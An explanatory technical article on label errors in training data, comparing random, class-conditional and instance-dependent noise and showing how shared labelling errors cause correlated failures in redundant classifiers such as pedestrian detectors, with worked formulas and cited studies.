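# Systematic and random label errors, and the correlated failures they cause in trained models

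## Kinds of label error and what redundant models are for

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a machine-learning model. It is mainly a problem in supervised learning, where a training algorithm receives inputs paired with labels and adjusts a model until its outputs agree with the labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses the standard classroom example, in which the inputs are photographs and the labels are "cat" and "dog". The algorithm learns which animal a photograph shows only from its label, which a person or a program assigned. Human mistakes, ambiguous pictures, faulty annotation software and broken sensors can all make that label wrong.

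Every input has a true label, the class it belongs to, and a recorded label, the class written in the dataset. The noise rate is the fraction of inputs, in the whole dataset or in a stated group, whose two labels differ. Whoever trains the model normally sees only the recorded label, so *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) treats the true label as a latent quantity that must be estimated.

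The harm label errors do depends on their pattern as well as their rate. The pattern matters even more when engineers install a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, since a backup that has learned the same mistakes cannot catch them. To test whether this arrangement tolerates random label errors but not systematic ones, researchers must first define both terms, and the literature does so in more than one way.

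### Three noise models

Random flips, or symmetric noise, are the simplest case. Each label changes with the same probability δ, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one. For K classes, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the rule that amounts to this:

P(recorded = i | true = i) = 1 − δ

P(recorded = j | true = i) = δ / (K − 1), for every j other than i

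An annotator labeling thousands of street photographs will occasionally hit the wrong key. With ten classes and a noise rate of 9%, each of the nine wrong classes turns up 1% of the time, whatever the photograph shows. Published noise rates are not always comparable. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the correct one, so if 30% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are nominally "corrupted", only 27% are actually wrong.

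Under class-conditional noise, the chance and the direction of an error depend on the true class. A leopard is more likely to end up under "jaguar" than under "bathtub", to take the example from *Confident Learning*. The particular photograph x still plays no part, and drops out of the probability:

P(recorded = j | x, true = i) = P(recorded = j | true = i) = T(i, j)

The numbers T(i, j) form the transition matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class. For a dataset of street scenes it might look like this (the figures are invented):

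| True class | Recorded as pedestrian | Recorded as cyclist | Recorded as roadside object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Cyclist | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Roadside object | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Each row adds up to 1. Symmetric noise is the special case in which all the off-diagonal entries are equal. The probabilities in the table depend only on the true class, so a pedestrian in full daylight and a pedestrian half hidden behind a van have the same 4% chance of being labeled as a cyclist.

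That restriction is often unrealistic, and instance-dependent noise removes it. The probability becomes P(recorded = j | x, true = i), which may differ from one input to the next, so no single matrix can describe it. Islam and his co-authors produce such noise by degrading clean images and having a pool of classifiers label the results. In one case, noise thickens the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the opening at the top closes and the digit looks like a 9. In another, a dog loses contrast until only a silhouette is left, which could also be a black cat. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of sports cars, some of which look much more like classic cars than others do and are therefore easier to mislabel.

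Instance-dependent noise ranges from mild to extreme. Diochnos discusses a mild two-class form called Massart noise, in which the error rate varies between inputs but stays below one half for all of them, so the right label is always more likely. Drory et al. imagine an extreme case, an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks all poodles as cats. The probability of a wrong label is then 1 for a poodle and 0 for any other dog. The threshold between these cases is the noise rate above which a wrong label becomes the most frequent one for an input.

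*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) sets out three terms from statistics for label noise. Noise is "completely at random" when it depends on neither the class nor the features of the input, "at random" when it depends only on the class, and "not at random" when it depends on both. Labeling a wolf as a husky because the two animals look alike is therefore an error "at random", although it isn't random in the ordinary sense.

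### What "systematic" means

Researchers differ on whether they call class-conditional confusion systematic or random. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for wrong labels with a method that assumes class-conditional noise. They consider this assumption reasonable because a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. After crowd workers reviewed the suspect labels, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the noise was "primarily systematic mislabeling, not just random noise". Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, similarly describe "systematic confusion between classes", with wolves labelled as huskies at a roughly constant rate regardless of background or angle.

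Drory and colleagues call this kind of noise "randomly spread" because the choice of wrong label depends on the clean label but not on the content of the image. The term covers even the extreme case in which each class has only one possible replacement. They contrast it with "locally concentrated" noise, which they illustrate with the poodles.

The disagreement is about what "systematic" and "random" mean. Suppose one in five wolf photographs, chosen at random, is labelled "husky". If we know that a wolf's label is wrong, we can predict the wrong label with some confidence, but we can't predict which wolves are mislabelled, and most photographs that resemble a mislabelled one will have the right label. Northcutt and his co-authors call these errors systematic because wolves tend to be mislabelled as one particular class. Drory and his co-authors call them random because they aren't concentrated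 in any particular group of similar photographs. In the poodle example, both the wrong label and the kind of photograph that receives it are fixed, so anyone who knows the annotator's habit can predict the error from the picture.

For training a model, it is more useful to know where the errors occur. A label error is systematic in this narrower sense if it is predictable from the input, so that labelling similar inputs again by the same rule repeats it. The finding about the ten datasets does not establish that their errors are systematic in this sense. The crowd workers' review showed that many labels were wrong and that people could often agree on a better one. It did not test whether some kinds of tiger photograph are mislabelled "cheetah" more often than others, and the search method assumed that they are not.

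Label errors also vary in how predictable they are. Zhu and his co-authors point out that blurry X-rays are more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones, which makes the noise instance-dependent. But if readers get a particular X-ray wrong four times in ten, a new reading will probably be correct, whereas more readings by the poodle annotator won't help. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* similarly distinguishes noise that flips the labels of whole clusters of similar inputs from noise that affects inputs near the border between two classes. Both depend on the features of the input, but only the first looks like the result of a fixed rule.

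All of this concerns whether the errors in a single dataset follow from the inputs. With two models, there is a separate question of whether both receive the same copy of an error.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) defines redundancy as the deployment of several components, or channels, that pursue the same task in parallel. Suppose a car has two image classifiers connected to its front camera, and each outputs either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" for every frame. If the car brakes whenever at least one classifier outputs "pedestrian", it fails to brake for a pedestrian only when both classifiers miss that person. However, it has more false alarms than a car with one classifier, because a mistaken "pedestrian" from either channel is enough to stop it.

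Other arrangements compare or count the outputs. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the two most typical ones. In a duplex system, a disagreement between the two components reveals an error, and the system can switch to a safe state. A triplex system can keep working because it uses the output that at least two of its three components share. Neither design protects against components making the same error at the same time, because the duplex system finds no disagreement and the triplex system accepts the wrong output as the majority.

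ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements that results directly from a single event or root cause. If the elements also fail in the same manner, it is a common mode failure. The standard's example is a pair of temperature sensors that monitor each other, with an alarm when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. A common mode failure shifts both readings but keeps them within 5 °C of each other, so the alarm does not go off. The equivalent for the two pedestrian classifiers is a matching failure, in which both output "no pedestrian" for a frame with a person in it.

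The value of a second channel therefore depends on how strongly its failures correlate with those of the first. If two classifiers each miss one pedestrian in a hundred, multiplying the probabilities gives a one in ten thousand chance that both miss the same pedestrian, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* uses the term "dependent failures" for cases in which this multiplication gives the wrong answer.

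The usual remedy is diversity, building the channels differently so that no single cause affects both. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends that redundant components differ in their type of model, learning data and development team. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicles* (2020) cites earlier experiments with conventional software, including a NASA-funded one from 1986 on missile detection, as evidence that diversity can bring significant gains, though usually much smaller ones than independent failures would give. The 2021 study of AI perception found evidence that simple neural networks using data from the same sensor cannot generally be assumed to have weakly correlated errors.

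Labels are one route by which a single cause can reach both channels. Suppose that the people who labelled the street scenes had instructions to treat anyone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, and that the dataset consequently has such people under "no pedestrian". Suppose also that, in one ordinary photograph of a man at a kerb, an annotator simply hit the wrong key. What each classifier receives depends on where its labels come from:

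| Error | Both classifiers train on the same recorded labels | Each classifier trains on labels from its own labelling run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key on one photograph | Both receive the wrong label | The other classifier very probably receives the right label |
| Instruction about people pushing bicycles | Both receive the wrong label | Both receive the wrong label if the second team works to the same instruction |

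Separate labelling runs are effective against slips. If each run gets 5% of its labels wrong at random and there are only two classes, both runs are wrong on the same photograph about once in 400. Separate runs don't help against errors in the labelling instruction unless somebody also changes the instruction. If the classifiers share a dataset, both get both kinds of error, so even an error that can't be predicted from the input can be common to both classifiers.

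### Random flips as development faults

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with dangerous malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, has its own distinction between random and systematic failures. It comes from IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts for road vehicles. IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one "occurring at a random time" from degradation mechanisms in the hardware, and EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* gives the same wording. A worn-out capacitor is a typical case. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operational procedures, documentation or other relevant factors can eliminate it.

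Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, found these definitions "more than a little mystifying" and the one for random hardware failure incomplete, citing the awkward case of stray photons that change a bit in memory. The wording is still current because the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains the published one. Its successor is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), introduces definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

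Neither definition is about annotators. Under the broader definition in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, errors that people make in routine work through inattention, stress or tiredness also count as random failures. The annotator's wrong keypress fits this description well, at least at the moment it happens.

However, once a wrong label is in the dataset, it is a systematic fault by the IEC's criterion, because it was introduced during development, even if it got there by pure chance. A random hardware failure occurs in one component at some moment, and a worn part in one classifier's processor gives no reason to expect the same fault in the other's. The wrong label is present in every training run of every model that uses the dataset, and new hardware does not remove it. Somebody has to correct the record or leave out the photograph. The white paper on certified systems accordingly lists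 different training datasets among the possible dissimilarities between components, as a precaution against corruption of the training set. Two networks with different architectures but the same training dataset lack that dissimilarity.

A model trained on a wrong label does not necessarily reproduce it. The photograph of the man at the kerb has many similar ones with correct labels, so a classifier that goes by the majority will still output "pedestrian" for him. The photographs of people pushing bicycles have no similar, correctly labelled examples to outweigh their wrong labels.

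## How much noise it takes to change the best possible prediction

For an idealised learner, we can calculate when correct labels will outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the learner has enough data to determine exactly how often each label occurs for every input x, and always predicts the most frequent one. If all labels are correct, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier, meaning that no classifier makes fewer errors. It still makes some errors on ambiguous inputs. If 60% of the dark shapes that look a certain way are pedestrians, it predicts "pedestrian" for all of them and is wrong 40% of the time.

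An idealised learner has unlimited data and predicts the most frequent label for each input. Label noise harms it only by changing which label is most frequent. A real network can do worse because it has finite data and may memorise individual labels, but the idealised case shows which errors more data can fix.

Let p_k(x) be the probability that the true class of x is k, and q_k(x) the probability that its recorded label is k. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call q the noisy posterior and write it as a sum over the true classes:

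q_k(x) = Σ_i P(recorded = k | x, true = i) · p_i(x)

An example labeled "husky" may be a husky with a correct label, or a wolf or other animal with a wrong one, and the sum adds the probabilities of these cases. The learner's prediction changes wherever the class with the largest q differs from the class with the largest p.

### Random flips

For random flips at a noise rate δ among K classes, the sum simplifies to

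q_k(x) = (1 − δK/(K − 1)) · p_k(x) + δ/(K − 1)

Random flips multiply every class's probability by the same factor and then add the same constant. As long as the factor is positive, the classes stay in the same order and the learner's predictions don't change. The factor reaches zero when the flip rate δ is (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten, and 99.9% for a dataset with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet.

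With ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 0.556 and the constant is 0.044. For a photograph that is certainly a cat, the recorded labels then look like this at various noise rates:

| Noise rate | Recorded as "cat" | Recorded as each of the nine other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% | 10.6% |

At 40% noise, "cat" is still more than thirteen times as frequent as any other label. The best prediction also stays the same for ambiguous photographs. If an indistinct animal is a cat with probability 55% and a dog with probability 45%, the recorded labels are 35% "cat" and 29% "dog". "Cat" still leads, but by under 6 points instead of 10, so the lead takes more data to detect.

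The same holds for whole classifiers as for single inputs. With two classes and a noise rate of δ, a classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with a fraction δ + (1 − 2δ)R of the recorded labels. At 30% noise, a classifier with 5% true error disagrees with 32% of the labels, and one with 10% true error disagrees with 34%. The more accurate classifier still disagrees with fewer labels. Diochnos describes this as random noise preserving the expected ordering of hypotheses. Choosing the classifier that best fits the recorded labels is therefore a sound strategy, even if that classifier disagrees with about a third of them.

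Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turn this into a theorem about learning from growing datasets. They consider a learner that estimates the noisy posterior and predicts the class with the highest estimate. The estimates must be L1-consistent, which means that their total absolute error, averaged over inputs, goes to zero as the dataset grows:

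E[ Σ_k | estimate of q_k(X) − q_k(X) | ] → 0

If the noise consists of random flips at a rate below (K − 1)/K, the learner's error rate on correct labels then converges to that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. The proof solves the formula above for p_k:

p_k(x) = (q_k(x) − δ/(K − 1)) / (1 − δK/(K − 1))

Below the tipping point the denominator is positive, so a larger q_k always goes with a larger p_k. The learner can rank the classes correctly without knowing δ.

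Applying this theorem to deep learning relies on earlier proofs that certain neural networks are consistent, meaning that their outputs approach the label frequencies (60% "cat" in the example above). Some of these proofs cover fully connected and convolutional networks with fewer parameters than training examples. A more recent one covers a network with more parameters than examples, given a suitable initialisation, step size and number of training steps. Nobody has shown that every trained network is consistent. Consistency is sufficient for the theorem's result but not necessary, and Priebe and colleagues did not enforce it in their simulations, where accuracy still fell only slowly up to the limit. An earlier guarantee, for a network with one hidden layer and early stopping, covered noise rates only up to 1/(4(K − 1)), which is less than 3% for ten classes.

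### When errors favour one class

Random flips spread the errors over K − 1 wrong classes, so the correct label stays the most common more easily than under class-conditional noise, which can put all the errors into one class. For a photograph that is certainly a wolf, the "wolf" row of the transition matrix gives the frequencies of the recorded labels, and the best prediction stays right as long as the diagonal entry is the largest in that row. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that this condition is necessary and sufficient when every input has only one possible true class.

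Suppose that a fraction δ of wolves have wrong labels, and that a share t of those errors goes to the most common wrong class, "husky". The correct label wins if 1 − δ > δt, so the tipping point is

δ = 1/(1 + t)

If all the errors go to "husky", t is 1 and the tipping point is 1/2, regardless of the number of classes. If 80% of them do, the tipping point is 56%. If the errors spread evenly over s wrong classes, t is 1/s and the tipping point is s/(s + 1), the formula that Oyen and colleagues give. That is 67% for two wrong classes, 83% for five, and (K − 1)/K again for all K − 1.

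The best prediction for wolves depends on the error rate among wolves, which can be high even when the overall noise rate is low. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and annotators label 60% of wolves as huskies but make no other mistakes. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, far below any tipping point in the table, but the learner predicts "husky" for every wolf and loses 10% of its accuracy.

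Oyen and colleagues go beyond the tipping point and derive a curve for accuracy as the noise increases. For random flips, and an input whose true class has probability p, it is

accuracy ≈ p / (1 + b^z), with z = (K/(K − 1)) · (2p − 1) · (δ − (K − 1)/K)

where b is an arbitrary large number. The proofs in their appendix use three approximations to get there. They replace the choice of the most frequent label with a softmax, a smooth function that approximates it when b is large. They replace the true class's lead over each rival with 2p − 1, which is the smallest lead possible. And they reduce the sum over all the rival classes to a single term.

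Because of the last step, the curve gives an accuracy of p/2 at the tipping point. The exact accuracy there is 1/K, since all labels are equally frequent and the learner can only guess. With ten classes and p = 0.9, the curve gives 45%, while the exact value is 10%. The curve places the drop correctly but shows a smooth decline, whereas the exact drop is sudden.

Their formula for class-conditional noise replaces K − 1 with s in the noisy posterior for random flips. This is not generally valid, because a class receives wrong labels only from the particular classes that annotators confuse with it. Suppose there are ten classes and 40% noise, and errors always go to one wrong class, so s = 1. For an input that certainly belongs to one class, the formula gives that class a probability of 0.6 and each of the nine others 0.4, which adds up to 4.2 instead of 1.

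The comparison between the true class and the class that receives its errors, 0.6 against 0.4, is still right, so the tipping point of 1/2 holds for clear inputs, but not for ambiguous ones. Priebe and colleagues ran a simulation in which the label of each class k flips only to class k + 1. Under that rule, if an input belongs to class 1 with probability 55% and to class 2 with probability 45%, then at 30% noise class 1 keeps 0.7 × 55% = 38.5% of the recorded labels. Class 2 keeps 31.5% and gains 16.5% from class 1, for a total of 48%. The best prediction is now class 2, and the tipping point for this input is only about 15%.

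### The threshold shift with two classes

Two classes are enough to show how this works in general. Let p(x) be the probability that a frame contains a pedestrian. Annotators miss a pedestrian with probability r+ (a flip from positive to negative) and mark one who isn't there with probability r− (a flip from negative to positive). The probability that the recorded label is "pedestrian" is then

q(x) = (1 − r+) · p(x) + r− · (1 − p(x)) = r− + (1 − r+ − r−) · p(x)

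The learner outputs "pedestrian" when q(x) is above 1/2. Solving for p(x) gives the condition

p(x) > (1/2 − r−) / (1 − r+ − r−)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derive this threshold, assuming that r+ and r− add up to less than 1. Without noise it is 1/2. If annotators miss 30% of pedestrians and never invent one, it rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71:

| True probability of a pedestrian | Share of labels recorded as "pedestrian" | Best prediction with correct labels | Prediction from the noisy labels |
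|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66.5% | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 75% | 52.5% | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 70% | 49% | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| 60% | 42% | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| 40% | 28% | no pedestrian | no pedestrian |

The best prediction changes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" for every frame in which the probability of a pedestrian is between 50% and 71%. If half of all frames contain a pedestrian, only 15% of the labels are wrong. At r+ = 0.5 the threshold reaches 1, and the learner never outputs "pedestrian".

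The threshold shifts because the two flip rates differ, not because of the amount of noise. If annotators also marked 30% of empty frames as containing a pedestrian, the threshold would be 0.2/0.4, or 1/2 again. The learner would then make better predictions, even though the dataset would have twice as many wrong labels.

How much accuracy the shift costs depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. Priebe and colleagues cite a result that Gábor Lugosi published in 1992, for flip rates that are both below 1/2 and unknown to the learner. The lowest possible error rate is multiplied by

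1 + 2·|r+ − r−| / (1 − 2·max(r+, r−))

With rates of 0.3 and 0, the factor is 2.5, so an unavoidable error rate of 4% can rise to at most 10%. The learner's error on a kind of frame grows by the full factor only if the probability of a pedestrian is right at the new threshold, where the error rises from 29% to 71%. If that probability is 55%, the error rises from 45% to 55%. The error on frames outside the affected range does not change, so if no frames are ambiguous, the shift does not increase the error at all.

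Anyone who knows the flip rates can correct for the shift by changing the threshold. In this example, the right rule is to output "pedestrian" whenever more than 35% of the recorded labels are "pedestrian". In their 2026 work on X-rays, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 1/2 − (r+ − r−)/2 and let both rates vary from one input to the next.

### Errors that depend on the input

For instance-dependent noise the same arithmetic applies to each input separately, with the flip rates at that input. The average over the dataset plays no part. This can work in the learner's favour, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. They consider two classes and a flip rate f(x) that varies from input to input but is the same for both classes and always below 1/2. In that case

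q(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2)

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive everywhere, so q and p are always on the same side of 1/2 and the best prediction does not change for any input. This result covers the blurry X-ray that readers get wrong four times in ten, provided they are as likely to overlook a disease as to see one that isn't there. The noise in a dataset can therefore be predictable from the input, with many more errors on some images than on others, without misleading the idealised learner.

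Menon and colleagues also limit how much a less than ideal classifier can suffer. Its regret is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. If f(x) never exceeds ρ, then

regret on correct labels ≤ regret on noisy labels / (1 − 2ρ)

A learner that approaches the best fit to the noisy labels therefore also approaches the best classifier for the correct ones. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the worst local flip rate nears one half. The multiplier is 5 at a rate of 40% and 50 at 49%.

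These results require a learner flexible enough to treat every input separately. A restricted learner, such as a straight-line separator, may give up accuracy in one region to fit labels in another. The results also apply only to a decision threshold of 1/2. A car that should brake at a 10% chance of a pedestrian needs a threshold of 14% on the noisy labels where the local flip rate is 5%, and 26% where it is 20%, so no single threshold works for all frames.

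Label noise can even change how inputs rank by probability. If a frame has a 90% chance of containing a pedestrian and its labels flip 40% of the time, 58% of its labels will be "pedestrian". A frame with a 70% chance and a 10% flip rate will get 66%, so it ranks higher. Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays the same if, roughly, annotators err more often on more ambiguous inputs.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues extend the result about the best prediction to any number of classes, K, and show that its main condition is necessary. The error rate may vary between inputs, but at each input it must stay below (K − 1)/K, and the errors must be spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Any other pattern changes the best prediction for some possible set of ambiguous inputs, because even slightly more errors toward one wrong class can change which of two nearly tied classes is most likely.

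### What a small group of wrong labels costs

The annotator who marks all poodles as cats violates the condition completely. Suppose that poodles make up 2% of the photographs and that all other labels are correct. The learner outputs "cat" for every poodle and loses 2 percentage points of accuracy. More data from the same annotator doesn't reduce this loss, because the new poodles are also marked as cats. If the same 2% of wrong labels were random flips, the learner would lose no accuracy.

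The loss jumps when the annotator's error rate on poodles passes 50%. If the annotator marked 45% of poodles as cats, the learner would still get them all right, but at 55% it would get them all wrong, although the overall noise rate would rise only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

Moving one percentage point of an input's labels from the leading class to a rival narrows the lead by two points. Overturning a lead of g points therefore takes at least g/2 points of wrong labels, and it lowers accuracy on that input by g points. Across all inputs, the idealised learner's loss of accuracy is at most twice the overall noise rate. A noise rate of 2% lowers accuracy by at most four percentage points, and the loss comes close to that if annotators mislabel just over half of a group that makes up slightly less than 4% of the data.

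Oyen and colleagues argue that wrong labels do the most harm when they name the runner-up class, and this is correct because the top class has its smallest lead over that class. They also argue that the worst inputs to mislabel are the clearest ones, far from the border between classes, but counted per wrong label, clear and ambiguous inputs are equally good targets for this learner. Changing the prediction for a clear input does more harm, but it also takes proportionally more wrong labels. If errors on clear examples do more damage in practice, the reason must lie in how real networks generalise from them. Oyen and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that their theory is limited to the Bayes-optimal classifier and that its relevance to practice is an empirical matter.

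A cleverer learning algorithm cannot generally avoid the permanent loss if it has only the noisy labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues measure, for each input, how much of the correct class's lead survives in the noisy labels. They call this the relative signal strength. If an input is certainly in class 2 and the recorded labels for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 30%, 60% and 10%, the lead over the nearest rival has shrunk from 100 points to 30, and the strength is 0.3. Where the best prediction changes, it is zero. Suppose that the strength exceeds some level κ on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. In the worst case, the average excess error of any learning algorithm is then at least

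((K − 1)/K) · ε + a term proportional to (1/κ) · √(1/n)

where n is the number of training examples. More data shrinks only the second term. An algorithm that ignores the noise and simply finds the best fit to the recorded labels has an excess error of at most about ε plus a similar shrinking term, provided that its set of candidate classifiers includes the best one for the noisy labels. It is therefore close to the best that any algorithm can guarantee. The small gap between ε and ((K − 1)/K) · ε exists because an algorithm that somehow knew which inputs were affected could guess at random there. With two classes, random guessing on the poodles would halve the loss from 2% to 1%.

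*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) also proves a lower limit proportional to the noise level. Both limits describe the worst pattern of errors that the assumptions allow, so they don't contradict the finding that random flips are harmless.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues examined how close real annotators come to the worst pattern, using CIFAR-10N, a version of the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In its noisiest set of labels, 40.21% are wrong. The researchers trained one linear classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy labels, both using image features from an existing network, and treated the outputs as estimates of p and q. From these estimates, they conjecture that the noise changes the best prediction for no more than 4% of images.

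Random flips at the same rate would change none of the best possible predictions, as in the worked example with ten classes, whereas the most harmful arrangement could remove up to 80% of the accuracy. Correct labels therefore appear to outvote most of the human errors in this dataset, leaving a small remainder that more labelling by the same people would not fix. The 4% is a rough figure because a linear classifier has limited ability to single out small groups of images, so it might miss a group like the poodles.

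## Why networks average out scattered errors, and when they copy them

The idealised learner is given how often each label occurs for every input. A real network usually gets only one recorded label for each photograph, right or wrong, so it can correct a wrong label only by using other photographs that it treats as similar. There are two accounts of how this happens, one about the updates during training and the other about the finished network's outputs.

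### Updates that cancel

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the recorded labels, and changes the network's weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the average mismatch. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of mismatch, each example pushes the network's score for class k by an amount proportional to

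(1 if the recorded label is k, otherwise 0) − ŷ_k

where ŷ_k is the probability that the network currently gives to class k. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes 10%. A photograph recorded as "cat" then pushes the "cat" score up by 0.9 and every other score down by 0.1. Ten photographs of cats that carry ten different labels push each score up once by 0.9 and down nine times by 0.1, which adds up to zero. Ten photographs all recorded as "cat" push the "cat" score up by 9 in total.

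Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, propose this cancellation as a possible explanation for the robustness they observed. If there are m classes and α randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one, the average mismatch is proportional to

−log ŷ_true − (α/m) · Σ_k log ŷ_k

The first term is smallest when the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and the second when it gives all classes the same probability. Their sum is smallest when ŷ_true is (1 + α/m)/(1 + α), the true class's share of the recorded labels. With ten classes and 100 random labels per clean one, the true class gets a probability of 10.9% and each wrong class gets 9.9%. The noise makes the probabilities nearly equal, but the true class still has the highest.

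In a finite batch, the random pushes only roughly balance. At that noise level, a batch of 128 examples contains on average between one and two from the correctly labelled set. Rolnick and colleagues therefore describe noise as reducing the effective batch size. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that it became more robust to noise as they increased the batch size from 32 to 256. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the formula above, and accuracy no longer fell as α rose. This supports the explanation, but the simulation also replaced the individual wrong labels with their average, so the network had no wrong labels to memorise.

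In ordinary training, the wrong labels stay the same on every pass through the dataset, so a mislabelled photograph of a cat repeatedly pushes the network toward the same wrong answer. The pushes from scattered errors cancel in what the network learns about cats in general, but nothing cancels the part specific to this photograph. After enough passes, the network may reproduce the photograph's wrong label.

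### A vote among neighbours

K-nearest neighbours classifies a new input by finding the K most similar training examples and choosing their most frequent label. Drory and colleagues observed that a trained image network behaves much the same way, with output probabilities close to the label shares among nearby training examples. When they replaced 30% of CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 73% and each other class about 3%, which matches the label shares in its training data. They also compared outputs directly with neighbours' label shares on clean data and found them close. However, they chose the best-fitting number of neighbours, from 10 to 300, separately for each image, which favours a match.

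For two classes, the reliability of such a vote is easy to calculate. Suppose a new photograph has 15 neighbours that all truly belong to its class, and each of their labels is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if at least eight labels are wrong:

P(wrong vote) = Σ_{j=8}^{15} C(15, j) · δ^j · (1 − δ)^(15−j)

Here C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 15 labels are wrong. The same calculation for other neighbourhood sizes gives:

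| Noise rate | 1 neighbour | 5 neighbours | 15 neighbours | 101 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% | practically 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |

With two classes and 15 neighbours, the vote is wrong about once in 240 cases when 20% of labels are randomly flipped, and about once in five when 40% are, even though the tipping point is 50%. The idealised learner would make no mistakes at either rate, because its neighbourhoods are infinitely large. Having more classes reduces errors, because the wrong votes are split among them. With ten classes and 40% random flips, a vote of 15 neighbours is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, counting ties as wrong.

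Drory and colleagues' general formula adds up the probabilities of all splits of the K votes in which the correct label leads. In most cases, the accuracy of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet followed the curves the formula predicts. When the wrong labels were spread over ten classes, accuracy dropped noticeably only near 90% noise, and when each class had a single replacement label, it held until nearly 50%. The idealised learner has the same tipping points. The networks lost this resistance to noise when the wrong labels were concentrated in groups of similar images.

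The researchers trained these networks with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. They expected that memorising wrong labels would make the networks less resistant to label errors.

### Learning from mostly wrong labels

The most extreme evidence for averaging comes from Rolnick and colleagues. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each, and tested the networks on clean images. Their random labels could be correct by chance, so the table also gives the share of all training labels that were right:

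| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Labels that were right | Best network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 4-layer convolutional network | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 101-layer residual network | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 18-layer residual network | 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy counts an output as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The noise rate was below the tipping point in all three cases, though only just on MNIST, where the noise rate was 89.1% and the tipping point was 90%. Larger networks tolerated the noise better, but even a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40% accuracy on MNIST at the highest noise level.

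These results come from adding noisy examples to a fixed number of clean ones. In a dataset of fixed size, every wrong label replaces a right one, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones. The results therefore don't mean that 89% of the labels in an existing dataset could be wrong without much harm. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each (22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when there were 50 for each (510,000 in total). The number of clean labels required grew slightly faster than the ratio of noisy to clean ones.

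The design could also have favoured averaging by repeating images, but repetition probably doesn't explain the result, at least for this small network and simple task. Most of the noisy examples were repeats of the clean images, so the same picture of a 7 appeared once labelled "7" and many more times with random labels. No network can reproduce contradictory labels for identical pictures, so the best it can do is match their frequencies. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took 2,500 clean MNIST images and drew the noisy examples either from the same images or from the rest of the dataset. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases.

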